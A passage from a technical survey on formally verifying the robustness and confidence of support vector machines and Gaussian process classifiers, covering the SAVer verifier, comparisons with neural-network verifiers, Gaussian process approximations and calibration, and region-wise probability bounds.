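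The paper makes a more serious mistake in a second example, $(1+2x_1-x_2)^2-\tfrac14(2+x_1+x_2)^2$ with both variables between −1 and 1. It gives an affine range of −6 to 14, but the value at $(1,-1)$ is 15. The calculation subtracts one error term from another where it should add them, and the correct affine range is −7 to 15. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 16, so neither method is always tighter, and SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap. These mistakes don't show that SAVer itself is faulty, but a soundness theorem covers only the method, so the code that implements it could still contain errors.

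### From the class to the confidence

A proof that bounds the score also bounds the probability that Platt scaling assigns, because the sigmoid increases with the score. For example, if $A=-2$ and $B=0$, the published score range of 0.20 to 3.07 corresponds to probabilities from about 0.60 to 0.998. The proof establishes the class but leaves the confidence anywhere from slightly above chance to near certainty.

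Most of that width comes from the verifier. The classifier is simple enough that its score can be minimised and maximised directly over the box. The true scores there range from about 0.89 to 2.35, so the true probabilities lie between about 0.86 and 0.99.

The width matters if a decision depends on the probability. Suppose that the positive class means "road clear" and a missed obstacle is three times as bad as a needless stop, so the vehicle may go only if the probability of a clear road is above 0.75. Going is the right decision everywhere in the box, but proving that the class is positive doesn't establish this. A verifier can tighten the bounds by cutting the box in half at $x_1=5$ and bounding each half separately, which is the basic step of branch and bound. With the printed weights and the corrected minimum, this raises the proved lower bound on the score from 0.14 to 0.57, which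 corresponds to a probability of 0.756, just above the threshold.

For a linear machine with two classes, no cutting is needed. Ignoring any limits on the features, the score ranges over exactly $f(x)\pm\delta\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the range of probabilities is exact too. But all these ranges describe the classifier's output probability. If the sigmoid is badly calibrated, a proof that its output stays above 0.75 does not mean that the road is clear at least 75% of the time.

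### Why voting loses completeness

With more than two classes, there is one machine for each pair of classes, and it votes for one of the two. SAVer computes an interval for the number of votes each class can get in the region. If it can prove that a machine chooses the same class throughout the region, that class gets one certain vote; otherwise, both classes get a possible vote. SAVer rules out a class if the most votes it could get is fewer than another class is certain to get.

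This method can fail even if the verifier is complete for each pair of classes. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and a region of only two inputs. Class 1 wins at both inputs with three votes out of four, but it loses to class 5 at the first and to class 4 at the second, so only two of its votes are certain. Class 5 beats two classes at the first input and the other two at the second. Because the verifier checks each pair separately, it can't rule out that class 5 gets all four votes and wins.

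The same thing happens if one machine per class computes a score and the highest score wins. For example, two classes might score 3 and 2 at one input and 1 and 0.5 at another. The first class leads both times, but the ranges 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 2 overlap. Bounding the difference between the two scores would solve this case. There is no equally simple fix for voting, although cutting the region into smaller parts can make some of the failed proofs succeed, but takes longer.

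When classes tie, common software picks one by a fixed rule, such as choosing the class with the lower index. SAVer treats the result as the set of tied classes, so it doesn't certify an answer that depends on the rule.

### Rounding

The calculations above assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and the exact lower bound is 1.006. Ordinary rounding stores 1.01, which is above the true bound, so the stored range may miss some outputs. Sound floating-point arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. SAVer does this with a standard C function, so its ranges are very slightly wider.

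The deployed classifier also rounds, so outward rounding covers its output only if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. A verifier that combines the support vectors into $w$ does not match a library that still adds them up one at a time. Engineers can deploy the form they verified, or require the bound to be on the correct side of zero by more than the largest possible rounding error.

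Such mismatches can affect verdicts in practice. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that passes the same property to several verifiers. In a test on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the solver Marabou proved one property, but its Python version reported a counterexample to it. The Python version had issued warnings about floating-point arithmetic, which may explain the contradiction.

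### Results on digits and clothes

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on two standard sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing, which is harder to classify). They trained machines with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (degrees 2, 3 and 9) on 1,000 to 60,000 images. They tried to prove robustness on the 10,000 test images, leaving out those that the machine misclassified.

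The Gaussian kernel allowed the most proofs, and affine forms yielded considerably more proofs than intervals. Intervals took a few milliseconds per image, and affine forms took at most half a second. Proofs were harder to obtain on Fashion-MNIST than on digits. The difference was especially clear when the border pixels could take any value, because clothes often reach the edge of the image while digits seldom do.

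Support vector machines trained on more images were provably robust on fewer test images. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting. Another possible cause is that more training images usually mean more support vectors, each of which adds to the verifier's pooled error. The share of successful proofs depends on both the classifier and the verifier, so it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

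They also ran SAVer on the misclassified images, where it could prove much less often that the wrong class stayed the same throughout the region. This suggests that a failed proof could warn of a possible error. But the warning would not work for unfamiliar inputs. Far from all support vectors, the score of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is close to its bias. If the bias is 0.5, a verifier can easily prove that the class is stable over a huge region, even though the classifier has no relevant data there.

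### The comparison with neural networks

The paper's most striking claim is that SAVer can prove far more about support vector machines than DeepPoly, another verifier based on abstract interpretation, can about neural networks. The comparison uses the first 100 MNIST test images and two neural networks. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, with deliberately perturbed examples added to make it more robust.

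| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian machine | Polynomial machine, degree 9 | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 98.9% | 75% | 97% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 97.8% | 25% | 92% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 10% | 80% |

The largest change, 0.030, is about 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. Ranzato and Zanella estimated the network figures from charts in the DeepPoly paper, so small differences mean little. With only about 100 images tested, even a perfect result is compatible with failure on up to 3% of all images, by the rule of three used earlier for the stop-or-go decision.

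The models also differ in accuracy. The polynomial machine's percentages are consistent with a total of 90 to 92 images, not 100. If the missing images are the ones it misclassified, it got 8 to 10 of the 100 wrong. A less accurate classifier can look more robust in such a table because the difficult images are excluded.

The larger problem is that the two verifiers are not equally tight. When DeepPoly proves robustness for 10% of images, the network may be robust on many more. An approximation that is slightly loose at each layer of a deep network can become very loose by the last one, whereas a support vector machine has only one or two nonlinear steps. The table therefore shows that these support vector machines were easier to verify with these tools, but not that they were more robust.

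Verifiers give a lower limit on the share of inputs at which a classifier is robust. Attacks give an upper limit, because each successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, attacked support vector machines and ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST and two sets of handwritten characters. The support vector machines generally kept more of their accuracy, which supports the direction of the earlier result.

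The support vector machine was not always more robust than adversarially trained networks. On one of the character sets, with changes of up to 0.157 per pixel, the Gaussian support vector machine kept 16.2% accuracy, while two adversarially trained networks kept 20.1% and 28.0%. Another classifier with a Gaussian kernel, trained with the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, kept 73.4%, although such models were less accurate than most others on unmodified images. The loss function and the tuning evidently matter a great deal, so comparing kernel machines with networks in general is too coarse. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were developed for networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines.

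### Tighter bounds from optimisation

SAVer's pooled error is largest for nonlinear kernels. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) tried to reduce this error in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*. Their verifier, SDVer, rewrites the machine as a small neural network, in which one layer computes products with the support vectors and another applies the kernel. It then searches the region for the lowest score, where a positive score means the original class.

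The method can be seen in the expression $z-x$, where $z$ must equal $x$ and both lie between 0 and 1. If we drop the condition $z=x$, the minimum falls from 0 to −1, which is the interval answer. The dual method instead adds a penalty for breaking the condition and minimises

$$z-x+\lambda(x-z)$$

over $z$ and $x$ separately. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, the result can't exceed the true minimum, because the penalty is zero whenever $z=x$. With $\lambda=0$ the bound is −1, and with $\lambda=1$ it is 0, which is exact. SDVer has many such conditions and adjusts their multipliers step by step. It can stop as soon as the bound is positive, since that already proves the class.

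Liu and colleagues compared the two verifiers on four pairs of classes, including easy pairs, such as the digits 0 and 1, and hard ones, such as shirts and coats. They used 100 test images for each pair. SDVer proved the same share as SAVer for linear kernels, the same or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and clearly more for Gaussian kernels. At least some of SAVer's failures with Gaussian kernels were therefore due to the verifier, not the classifier. But SDVer handles only two classes and is no faster than SAVer. Liu and colleagues allowed the search up to about 10 million steps.

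### Bounds from the slope of the score

Bounding how quickly the score can change takes less computation. If its slope is at most $L$ within a ball centered at $x$, the class can't change within a distance of $|f(x)|/L$, as long as that distance is no greater than the ball's radius. Hein and Andriushchenko developed guarantees of this type in 2017 for kernel classifiers and neural networks, using the greatest slope of the difference between two class scores near the input.

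For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, a crude version takes only a few lines. The kernel is steepest at a distance of $\sigma$ from the support vector, where its slope is about $0.61/\sigma$. The slope of the whole score is therefore never greater than $0.61\sum_i\alpha_i/\sigma$, and the class is safe within a distance of

$$\frac{\sigma\,|f(x)|}{0.61\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

With a score of 1, a width of 5 and weights that add up to 100, the guaranteed distance is about 0.08. For images of 784 pixels, a ball of that radius contains only those boxes in which each pixel changes by less than 0.003, a tenth of the largest change in the comparison with DeepPoly. The bound is small because it assumes that every support vector is at the worst distance and shifts the score in the same direction. Measuring the slope only near the input, as Hein and Andriushchenko did, makes the bound less pessimistic.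 Training that produces smaller weights and a wider kernel increases the guaranteed distance, but only if the score does not shrink too.

### Other properties and a general platform

Verification can also cover properties other than robustness to small changes in every feature. Pal (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, used abstract interpretation to check individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get the same decision. In the region of inputs being checked, for example, a protected attribute such as sex can vary while the other features stay fixed or nearly fixed. When a proof fails, the method also produces concrete counterexamples.

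The same work derives a measure of each feature's importance without using a data set. The toy proof suggests how this is possible. Its final affine form multiplies $\epsilon_1$ by 0.681 and $\epsilon_2$ by only 0.001, so near $(5,1)$ the score depends almost entirely on the first feature. In Pal's experiments, the measure tracked the classifier's stability under changes to its features much better than the usual method, which shuffles a feature's values and records the loss of accuracy.

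CAISAR, a more general tool, translates a support vector machine into the kind of computing graph that represents a neural network and passes the graph to existing network verifiers. In a test on ten MNIST images with a linear kernel, CAISAR and SAVer agreed on every image, proving eight cases and rejecting two. CAISAR took about 20 seconds per image, and SAVer took about 0.045 seconds. Because the kernel was linear, the agreement is an independent check of SAVer's voting and interval arithmetic, but not of its affine forms. Alberti and colleagues accept the slower speed because CAISAR can express many more properties, including ones that involve several models, and because SAVer no longer seems to be under development. They leave properties about confidence to future work.

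CAISAR can also include the scaling of inputs in the property. Most support vector machines receive features that software has already rescaled, and a change of 0.03 on that scale has no obvious physical meaning. Engineered features are even harder to relate to physical changes. If a program turns a camera image into 50 edge measurements, a proof for a box of measurements covers some combinations that no image could produce. It covers changes to the image only if someone also proves that those changes keep the measurements inside the box.

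## How does a Gaussian process classifier express doubt?

A Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of many functions that fit the training labels, whereas a support vector machine uses one boundary. With a suitable kernel, the average approaches one half far from the training data. But the quality of the resulting probability depends on the kernel and the approximations used to compute it.

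### From prior to prediction

The model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over latent functions before any labels arrive. In a Gaussian process, the latent values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Their mean is usually zero, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. In this role, the Gaussian kernel has two settings:

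$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ is the kernel width from the earlier sections. It determines how far an input must move before its latent value can change much. The signal variance $s^2$ determines how large latent values tend to be.

A sigmoid then maps each latent value to a probability. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, use $\Phi(f)$, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A latent value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a value of 2 gives 0.977. Because the prior mean is zero, every input has a predicted probability of 0.5 before training.

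The training labels turn the prior into a posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed label:

$$p(\mathbf f\mid \mathbf y)\;\propto\;\mathcal N(\mathbf f\mid 0,K)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(y_i f_i)$$

Here $\mathbf f$ holds the latent values at the $n$ training examples, and $K$ holds the kernel values between each pair of examples. Functions with the wrong sign at a training example lose most of their weight.

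The posterior also implies a distribution for the latent value at a new input. If that distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average probability has a simple form:

$$P(y=+1\mid x)=\int \Phi(f)\,\mathcal N(f\mid m,v)\,df=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

This works because $\Phi(f)$ is the chance that standard normal noise falls below $f$. The average is therefore the chance that $f$ minus the noise is positive, and this difference has mean $m$ and variance $1+v$.

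With a latent mean of 2 and no variance, the probability of the positive class is $\Phi(2)$, or 0.977. With the same mean and a variance of 8, it is $\Phi(2/3)$, or 0.75. If the positive class means "road clear" and going when the road is blocked is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle may go only when the probability is above 0.9. It therefore goes in the first case and stops in the second, while a classifier that used only the mean would go in both.

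A mean of 0.67 with no variance also gives a probability of 0.75. In that case the plausible functions all give the same probability, so the doubt comes from overlap between the classes and is aleatoric. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, the plausible functions give widely different probabilities, so much of the doubt is epistemic. The probability alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of doubt, but the mean $m$ and variance $v$ help to tell them apart.

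### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The exact posterior is not normal, because the factors $\Phi(y_i f_i)$ are not, and averaging over it requires an $n$-dimensional integral with no closed form. Even a single training example can make the posterior lopsided. Kuss and Rasmussen plot a case with a prior variance of 25 and one positive label. The label removes most of the negative half of the prior, leaving a peak near 1.9 and a long tail of larger values.

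Laplace's method, which Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification with Gaussian Processes*, applied to these classifiers, finds the peak and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. Expectation propagation instead fits a normal distribution with the right mean and variance. For the single example, the formulas give these values:

| Method | Latent mean | Latent variance | Share of latent values below zero | Probability that a second label at the same input is positive |
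|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.91 | 9.70 | 6% | 0.91 |
| Laplace | 1.85 | 5.47 | 21% | 0.77 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.91 | 9.70 | 10% | 0.88 |

With many examples, expectation propagation can't compute the overall mean and variance directly, so it replaces the factor for each label with a normal curve and improves these curves one at a time. For each example, it replaces the current curve with the exact factor and computes the mean and variance of the result. It then chooses a new curve that gives the same mean and variance when it takes the exact factor's place. It repeats this for all the examples until the curves stop changing. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that the procedure always converges, but they never saw it fail with this sigmoid.

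Laplace's method becomes even less accurate with more examples. In many dimensions, nearly all the probability of a normal distribution lies in a thin shell away from its centre. The labels rule out the parts of the shell where the latent values have the wrong signs, but the distribution's peak stays near the origin, where there is little probability. Laplace's method centres its approximation on that peak, so its latent means are too small and its probabilities are too close to one half. The two methods nearly agree when the signal variance is small, because the labels then change the prior only slightly.

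### How much the choice of approximation matters

Kuss and Rasmussen checked Laplace's method and expectation propagation against Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior and becomes exact if it runs long enough. They trained classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 5s, using 767 images for training and 773 for testing. Expectation propagation agreed closely with the sampler on both sets, whereas Laplace's method was too cautious. For one training digit, expectation propagation gave one class a probability below 0.1%, which agreed well with the samples, while Laplace's method gave it about 18%.

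They also ran ten-fold cross-validation on six data sets and included a support vector machine with Platt scaling. Besides the error rate, they report an information score in bits. It is the average $\log_2$ of the probability given to the true class, plus a constant chosen so that always predicting the class frequencies scores zero. With two equally common classes, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 1.

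| Data set | Examples | Error, Laplace | Error, expectation propagation | Error, support vector machine | Bits, Laplace | Bits, expectation propagation | Bits, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar returns | 351 | 8.84% | 7.99% | 5.69% | 0.591 | 0.661 | 0.681 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 3.21% | 3.21% | 3.21% | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 22.77% | 22.63% | 23.01% | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
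| Sex of crabs | 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 | 0.047 |
| Sonar echoes | 208 | 15.36% | 13.85% | 11.14% | 0.439 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 1,540 | 2.27% | 2.21% | 2.01% | 0.849 | 0.902 | 0.918 |

The two Gaussian process methods have similar error rates because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the latent mean, which Laplace's method usually gets right. Someone who tested only accuracy could miss the problem.

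On the crabs data set, all three classifiers got 2% wrong, or four crabs out of 200, but the support vector machine's information score was almost zero. If those four crabs account for the whole gap between its score and that of expectation propagation, each accounts for about 43 bits, which means the support vector machine gave the true class a probability of around $10^{-13}$ or less. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that Platt scaling can fit a poor curve when the held-out data contain too few errors. On three of the other data sets, though, the support vector machine had the best information score, so the table does not show that Gaussian processes give better probabilities on ordinary test data.

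Kuss and Rasmussen advise against Laplace's method, especially where the probabilities matter. The method tends to be underconfident, which helps in a vehicle for which a miss would be very harmful. But underconfidence is dangerous in an emergency brake that should act only when an obstacle is at least 90% likely. An obstacle that should get a probability of 99.9% might get 82%, and the brake would not act.

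Other approximations err toward overconfidence. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) compared more methods in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. One based on variational bounds, which replaces each label's factor with a simpler function below it, was strongly overconfident. Another, which chooses the normal distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) from the posterior, was only slightly overconfident. Expectation propagation again came closest to the sampler. In their software, expectation propagation took about ten times as long as Laplace's method, and the sampler took more than 500 times as long as Laplace's method.

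### What happens far from the training data

With a Gaussian kernel, the covariance between an input and every training example goes to zero as the input moves far from the training data. The labels then have no effect on the latent value there, so its mean returns to zero, its variance returns to $s^2$, and the probability returns to $\Phi(0)$, or 0.5.

In the example with one positive label, expectation propagation gives a probability of 0.88 at the training input. The probability falls to 0.70 at a distance of one length scale, 0.54 at two, and 0.50 at three. The support vector machine with a bias of 0.5 levelled off at 0.73 instead.

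The value of one half comes from the zero prior mean and doesn't estimate how many unfamiliar objects are obstacles. A different prior mean would give a different limit. A system that abstains between 0.2 and 0.8 will still hand over every remote input, which is what we want. The emergency brake with a 90% threshold won't engage at 0.5, so its designer has to handle unfamiliar inputs separately.

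A linear kernel behaves differently. The latent function is then $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with an uncertain weight vector $w$ of posterior mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$. At a distance $r$ from the origin in the direction of a unit vector $u$, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,\bar w\cdot u}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,u^{\top}Su}}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar w\cdot u}{\sqrt{u^{\top}Su}}\right)\quad\text{as } r\to\infty$$

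As the input moves farther out in a given direction, the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, so the probability tends to a constant that depends on the direction. For example, if the first weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the probability rises toward $\Phi(2)$, or 0.977, along the first feature. If the second weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability is 0.5 everywhere along the second feature.

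This is better than the linear support vector machine, whose probability tends to 1. But more training data reduce the standard deviations. If the first one falls to 0.2, the limit becomes $\Phi(5)$, which differs from 1 by less than one in a million. Even if the extra data all lie close to the origin, they make the classifier nearly certain about inputs a thousand times farther away. The linear kernel assumes that the same straight-line trend holds everywhere, and data near the origin can't test that assumption farther out.

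### When the kernel is wrong

Engineers usually fit $\ell$ and $s^2$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives the observed labels, averaged over the prior. On the radar and digit data, Kuss and Rasmussen found that settings with a high marginal likelihood also tended to predict well on test data. But the fit depends only on places with training examples.

A length scale that is too long makes the classifier confident too far from its training examples. In the one-label example, if the appropriate length scale is 1 but the fitted one is 3, an input at distance 3 gets a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.50. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the same effect in regression, where too long a length scale shrinks the stated variance and makes the model overconfident. With a very short length scale, each training example affects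 only its immediate surroundings, so nearly all new inputs get 0.5.

If the right answer changes slowly in one part of the input space and quickly in another, a single fitted length scale is a compromise. The probabilities will be too cautious in the first part and too confident in the second, and these errors may cancel in an average calibration figure.

Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows. With 784 independent features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages 1,568, and nearly all pairs are between 37 and 42 apart. With a length scale of 10, the typical kernel value is 0.0004 of its maximum, so ordinary test inputs seem as far from the training data as unusual ones. With a length scale of 40, it is 0.61 of the maximum, and the classifier can learn. But if one sensor reading is five standard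 deviations from its mean, the typical kernel value drops by less than 1%, and the latent variance hardly changes.

Pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which weakens this effect. A separate length scale for each feature can also help if the training data show which features matter. A feature that never varied in training gives no evidence about its own length scale. If that length scale happens to be long, the classifier ignores any change in the feature, including one that signals a new situation.

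An unfamiliar object can also lie close to the training data, because the kernel compares only the features it is given. If a program reduces each image to 50 edge measurements, and a new kind of road sign has nearly the same measurements as a stop sign, the Gaussian process gives it nearly the same latent mean and variance. The variance is small and the probability is high, as for a real stop sign. This is an example of the problem with features that Grimmett and colleagues warn about, and it applies equally to Gaussian processes built on the features of a neural network.

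### Cost and sparse approximations

Standard training factorises the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values, which takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the training set multiplies the time by eight. Fitting the kernel repeats this calculation for many kernel settings. Memory grows with $n^2$, and for the 901,491 hospital admissions behind the eCARTv5 score, the matrix would fill about 6.5 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Sparse approximations avoid the full matrix, but some of them change the variance, which is a main reason to use the method.

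The informative vector machine keeps only a subset of the examples, called the active set. According to *Extensions of the Informative Vector Machine* (2005), it picks points to minimise posterior entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the latent function. It includes each point's label by assumed density filtering, roughly a single pass of expectation propagation. With $d$ active examples out of $n$, the computation required is proportional to $d^2n$. For 100,000 examples and an active set of 500, that is 40,000 times less than $n^3$.

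This method leaves the prior unchanged, so with a Gaussian kernel the probability still returns to one half away from the active set. The variance near examples it left out is usually larger than a full Gaussian process would give. However, the classifier can be too confident where the labels it left out contradict the ones it kept.

The relevance vector machine, from Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, has the same form as a support vector machine but treats its weights as uncertain:

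$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,\phi_j(x),\qquad w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1/\alpha_j)$$

Each $\phi_j$ is usually a Gaussian bump centred on a training example. Training drives most $\alpha_j$ to infinity, which fixes those weights at zero, and the examples that remain are the relevance vectors. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, showed that in regression the stated uncertainty shrinks to the level of the measurement noise as inputs move away from the data. This happens because the variance of $f(x)$ before training is $\sum_j\phi_j(x)^2/\alpha_j$, and every bump is close to zero far from all the centres, so the model assumes in advance that the function is flat there.

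Their remedy adds one more bump, centred on the input to be predicted, with a prior variance equal to that of the training targets. The uncertainty then grows with distance from the training data, but each prediction needs the whole training set, so the machine is no longer sparse. They tested it on two regression problems and measured the average negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true value, where lower is better.

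| Data set | Relevance vectors kept | Relevance vector machine | With the extra bump | Full Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 27 of about 455 | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm | 252 of 2,000 | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

The extra bump closes only part of the gap. The full Gaussian process also had clearly smaller prediction errors, which suggests that the sparse models were too simple as well as too confident.

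In a classifier, the same defect is harder to see. The latent mean shrinks along with the variance, so without a bias the probability still tends to one half. But the small variance makes this 0.5 look like strong evidence that the two classes overlap, when there are no data there. A novelty check based on the variance would therefore accept these inputs when it should reject them. If the training data precisely determine a bias of 1, the probability tends to about 0.84, and the classifier has the same problem as the support vector machine.

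*Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) studies models that split the training set among several small Gaussian processes and combine their predictions. Splitting the data into ten equal parts cuts the matrix work by a factor of 100. However, the combined model's uncertainty estimates are too large because each small process is trained without most of the data. The paper proposes a correction that reduces this excess, though not at every probability level.

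*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) represents the kernel by $p$ learned features, so the main matrix has $p$ rows instead of $n$. Any kernel built from finitely many features has the same limitation as the relevance vector machine, because its variance at a remote input depends on the features' values there. The same paper notes that variational methods have become common for classification because they can handle class labels. These methods usually minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence that made predictions slightly overconfident in Nickisch and Rasmussen's tests, so their users should check for the same bias.

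Another approach, by Milios and colleagues, avoids the awkward posterior by converting class labels into numerical regression targets. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) explains that this substitute regression problem can be solved exactly and the results converted back into class probabilities. But the confidence of those probabilities depends partly on an adjustable parameter that sets how certain each training label is assumed to be.

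### Error bounds and corrections to the variance

Theorems that bound the error of Gaussian process regression all assume something about the true function. Some assume that it is a random draw from the prior. Under this assumption, *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* shows that the stated variance is a lower bound on the mean squared error if the kernel settings are the true ones. This result does not limit how large the error can be when the settings are wrong. Other theorems treat the true function as fixed and assume that it is about as smooth as the kernel implies, often with a known limit on its size. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that bounds for smoother or rougher functions need further assumptions, including some about where the data lie. A finite data set can't confirm such smoothness, because a function can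 always have a narrow spike between two measurements. The next section covers bounds over whole regions of inputs, which start from a trained model and need no assumptions about the true function.

Graziani and Ngom (2025) argue in *Kernel Model Validation* that a Gaussian process's uncertainty has only limited, qualitative value without a statement of how it is calibrated. They propose a formal test of the kernel, based on the fact that the predictions at several points should follow a joint normal distribution. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (2026) uses a related check. It rescales the prediction errors so that they would be independent with variance 1 if the model were right, adds up their squares, and inflates the variance when the total is implausible.

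*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) corrects the variance locally, because a single inflation factor can't fix a model that is too confident in one region and too cautious in another. It uses cross-validation to compare squared errors with predicted variances at the training inputs, then multiplies the variance at a new input by a weighted average of the nearby ratios. If squared errors in a neighbourhood are typically twice the predicted variance, the variance there doubles. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, instead change the inference to target good predictive distributions directly. In their experiments, the result was better calibrated than a standard Gaussian process when the model was wrong.

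These corrections rely on errors at inputs with a measured true value. An input far from the data has no such errors, so a local method must take its correction factor from the nearest data. Conformal versions, which *Design-marginal calibration* also studies, guarantee coverage only on average and only for exchangeable data.

Classification makes the variance harder to check because latent values are never observed. We can test the probability $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$ against labels, but many pairs of $m$ and $v$ give the same probability. At an input far from the training data with a latent mean of zero, variances of 0.1, 8 and 80 all give 0.5, so even many labelled examples there would not show which variance is right.

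## What can be proved about a Gaussian process classifier?

A verifier can find the lowest and highest probability that a Gaussian process classifier gives to a class anywhere in a region of inputs, to within any tolerance the user chooses. This bounds the model's confidence as well as the class it predicts. The calculation becomes slow when many features vary at once. Other researchers have proved different properties, one of which holds for the whole input space.

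### The lowest and highest probability in a region

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the positive class at $x$, and let $T$ be a region of inputs, such as a box around a test image. The verifier looks for

$$\pi_{\min}(T)=\min_{x\in T}\pi(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\max}(T)=\max_{x\in T}\pi(x)$$

If $\pi_{\min}$ is above 0.5, the classifier assigns the positive class to every input in the region. If the positive class means "road clear" and the vehicle may go only when the probability of that class exceeds 0.9, a minimum above 0.9 proves that the vehicle goes throughout the region. In a region with no training examples, a maximum below 0.9 proves that the vehicle always stops.

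No general method finds these two values exactly, because $\pi$ can have many local minima and maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) shows how to bound them and tighten the bounds step by step. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more kernels and to regression.

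### Bounding the latent mean and variance

The latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training example. With a Gaussian kernel, each kernel value is $s^2e^{-\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ grows with the squared distance between the input and the training example. Within a box, $\varphi$ has a smallest and a largest value. Between these values, the curve $e^{-\varphi}$ lies above its tangent at the midpoint and below the straight line that joins its ends.

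To bound the mean from below, the verifier uses the tangent for training examples with positive weights and the joining line for those with negative weights. The sum is then a parabola in each feature, and finding its minimum over the box takes only elementary algebra. Swapping the two lines gives the upper bound.

Patanè and colleagues describe the tangent correctly, but the formula in their preprint gives a line parallel to it through the left end of the curve. When $\varphi$ ranges from 0 to 2, that line is at 0.63 at $\varphi=1$, while the curve is at 0.37. A program that uses this formula could therefore report false proofs, even if the researchers' own code is correct.

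The variance is harder to bound. It equals the prior variance minus a quadratic function of the kernel values, so standard solvers can find its upper bound by solving a convex problem. The lower bound requires minimizing a function with many local minima, which is too hard to do exactly, so the verifier computes a value guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum. This takes $2n+1$ linear programs for each box, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

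### From latent values to a probability

The class probability is the average of a sigmoid over the normal distribution of the latent value. To bound this average from below, the verifier divides the range of latent values into intervals. For each interval, it multiplies the sigmoid's lowest value by the smallest probability that the latent value falls there, given the bounds on the mean and variance. The sum of these products can't exceed the class probability at any point in the box.

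With two classes and the sigmoid $\Phi$, the formula $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$ makes the intervals unnecessary. A higher mean always raises the probability, while a higher variance moves it towards one half. The worst case therefore combines the lowest possible mean with the highest possible variance if that mean is positive, and with the lowest possible variance if it is negative. Patanè and colleagues proved that the same combinations are the worst cases for the logistic sigmoid.

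### One split, worked through

As an invented example, suppose that one feature $x$ varies between 0 and 1, the latent mean is $1+2x$, and the latent variance is $8x$. The exact ranges of both functions are easy to see.

| Part of the region | Latent mean | Latent variance | Proved lower bound on the probability | Actual probability at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 8 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
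| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0.673 | 0.807 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 0.748 | 0.828 |

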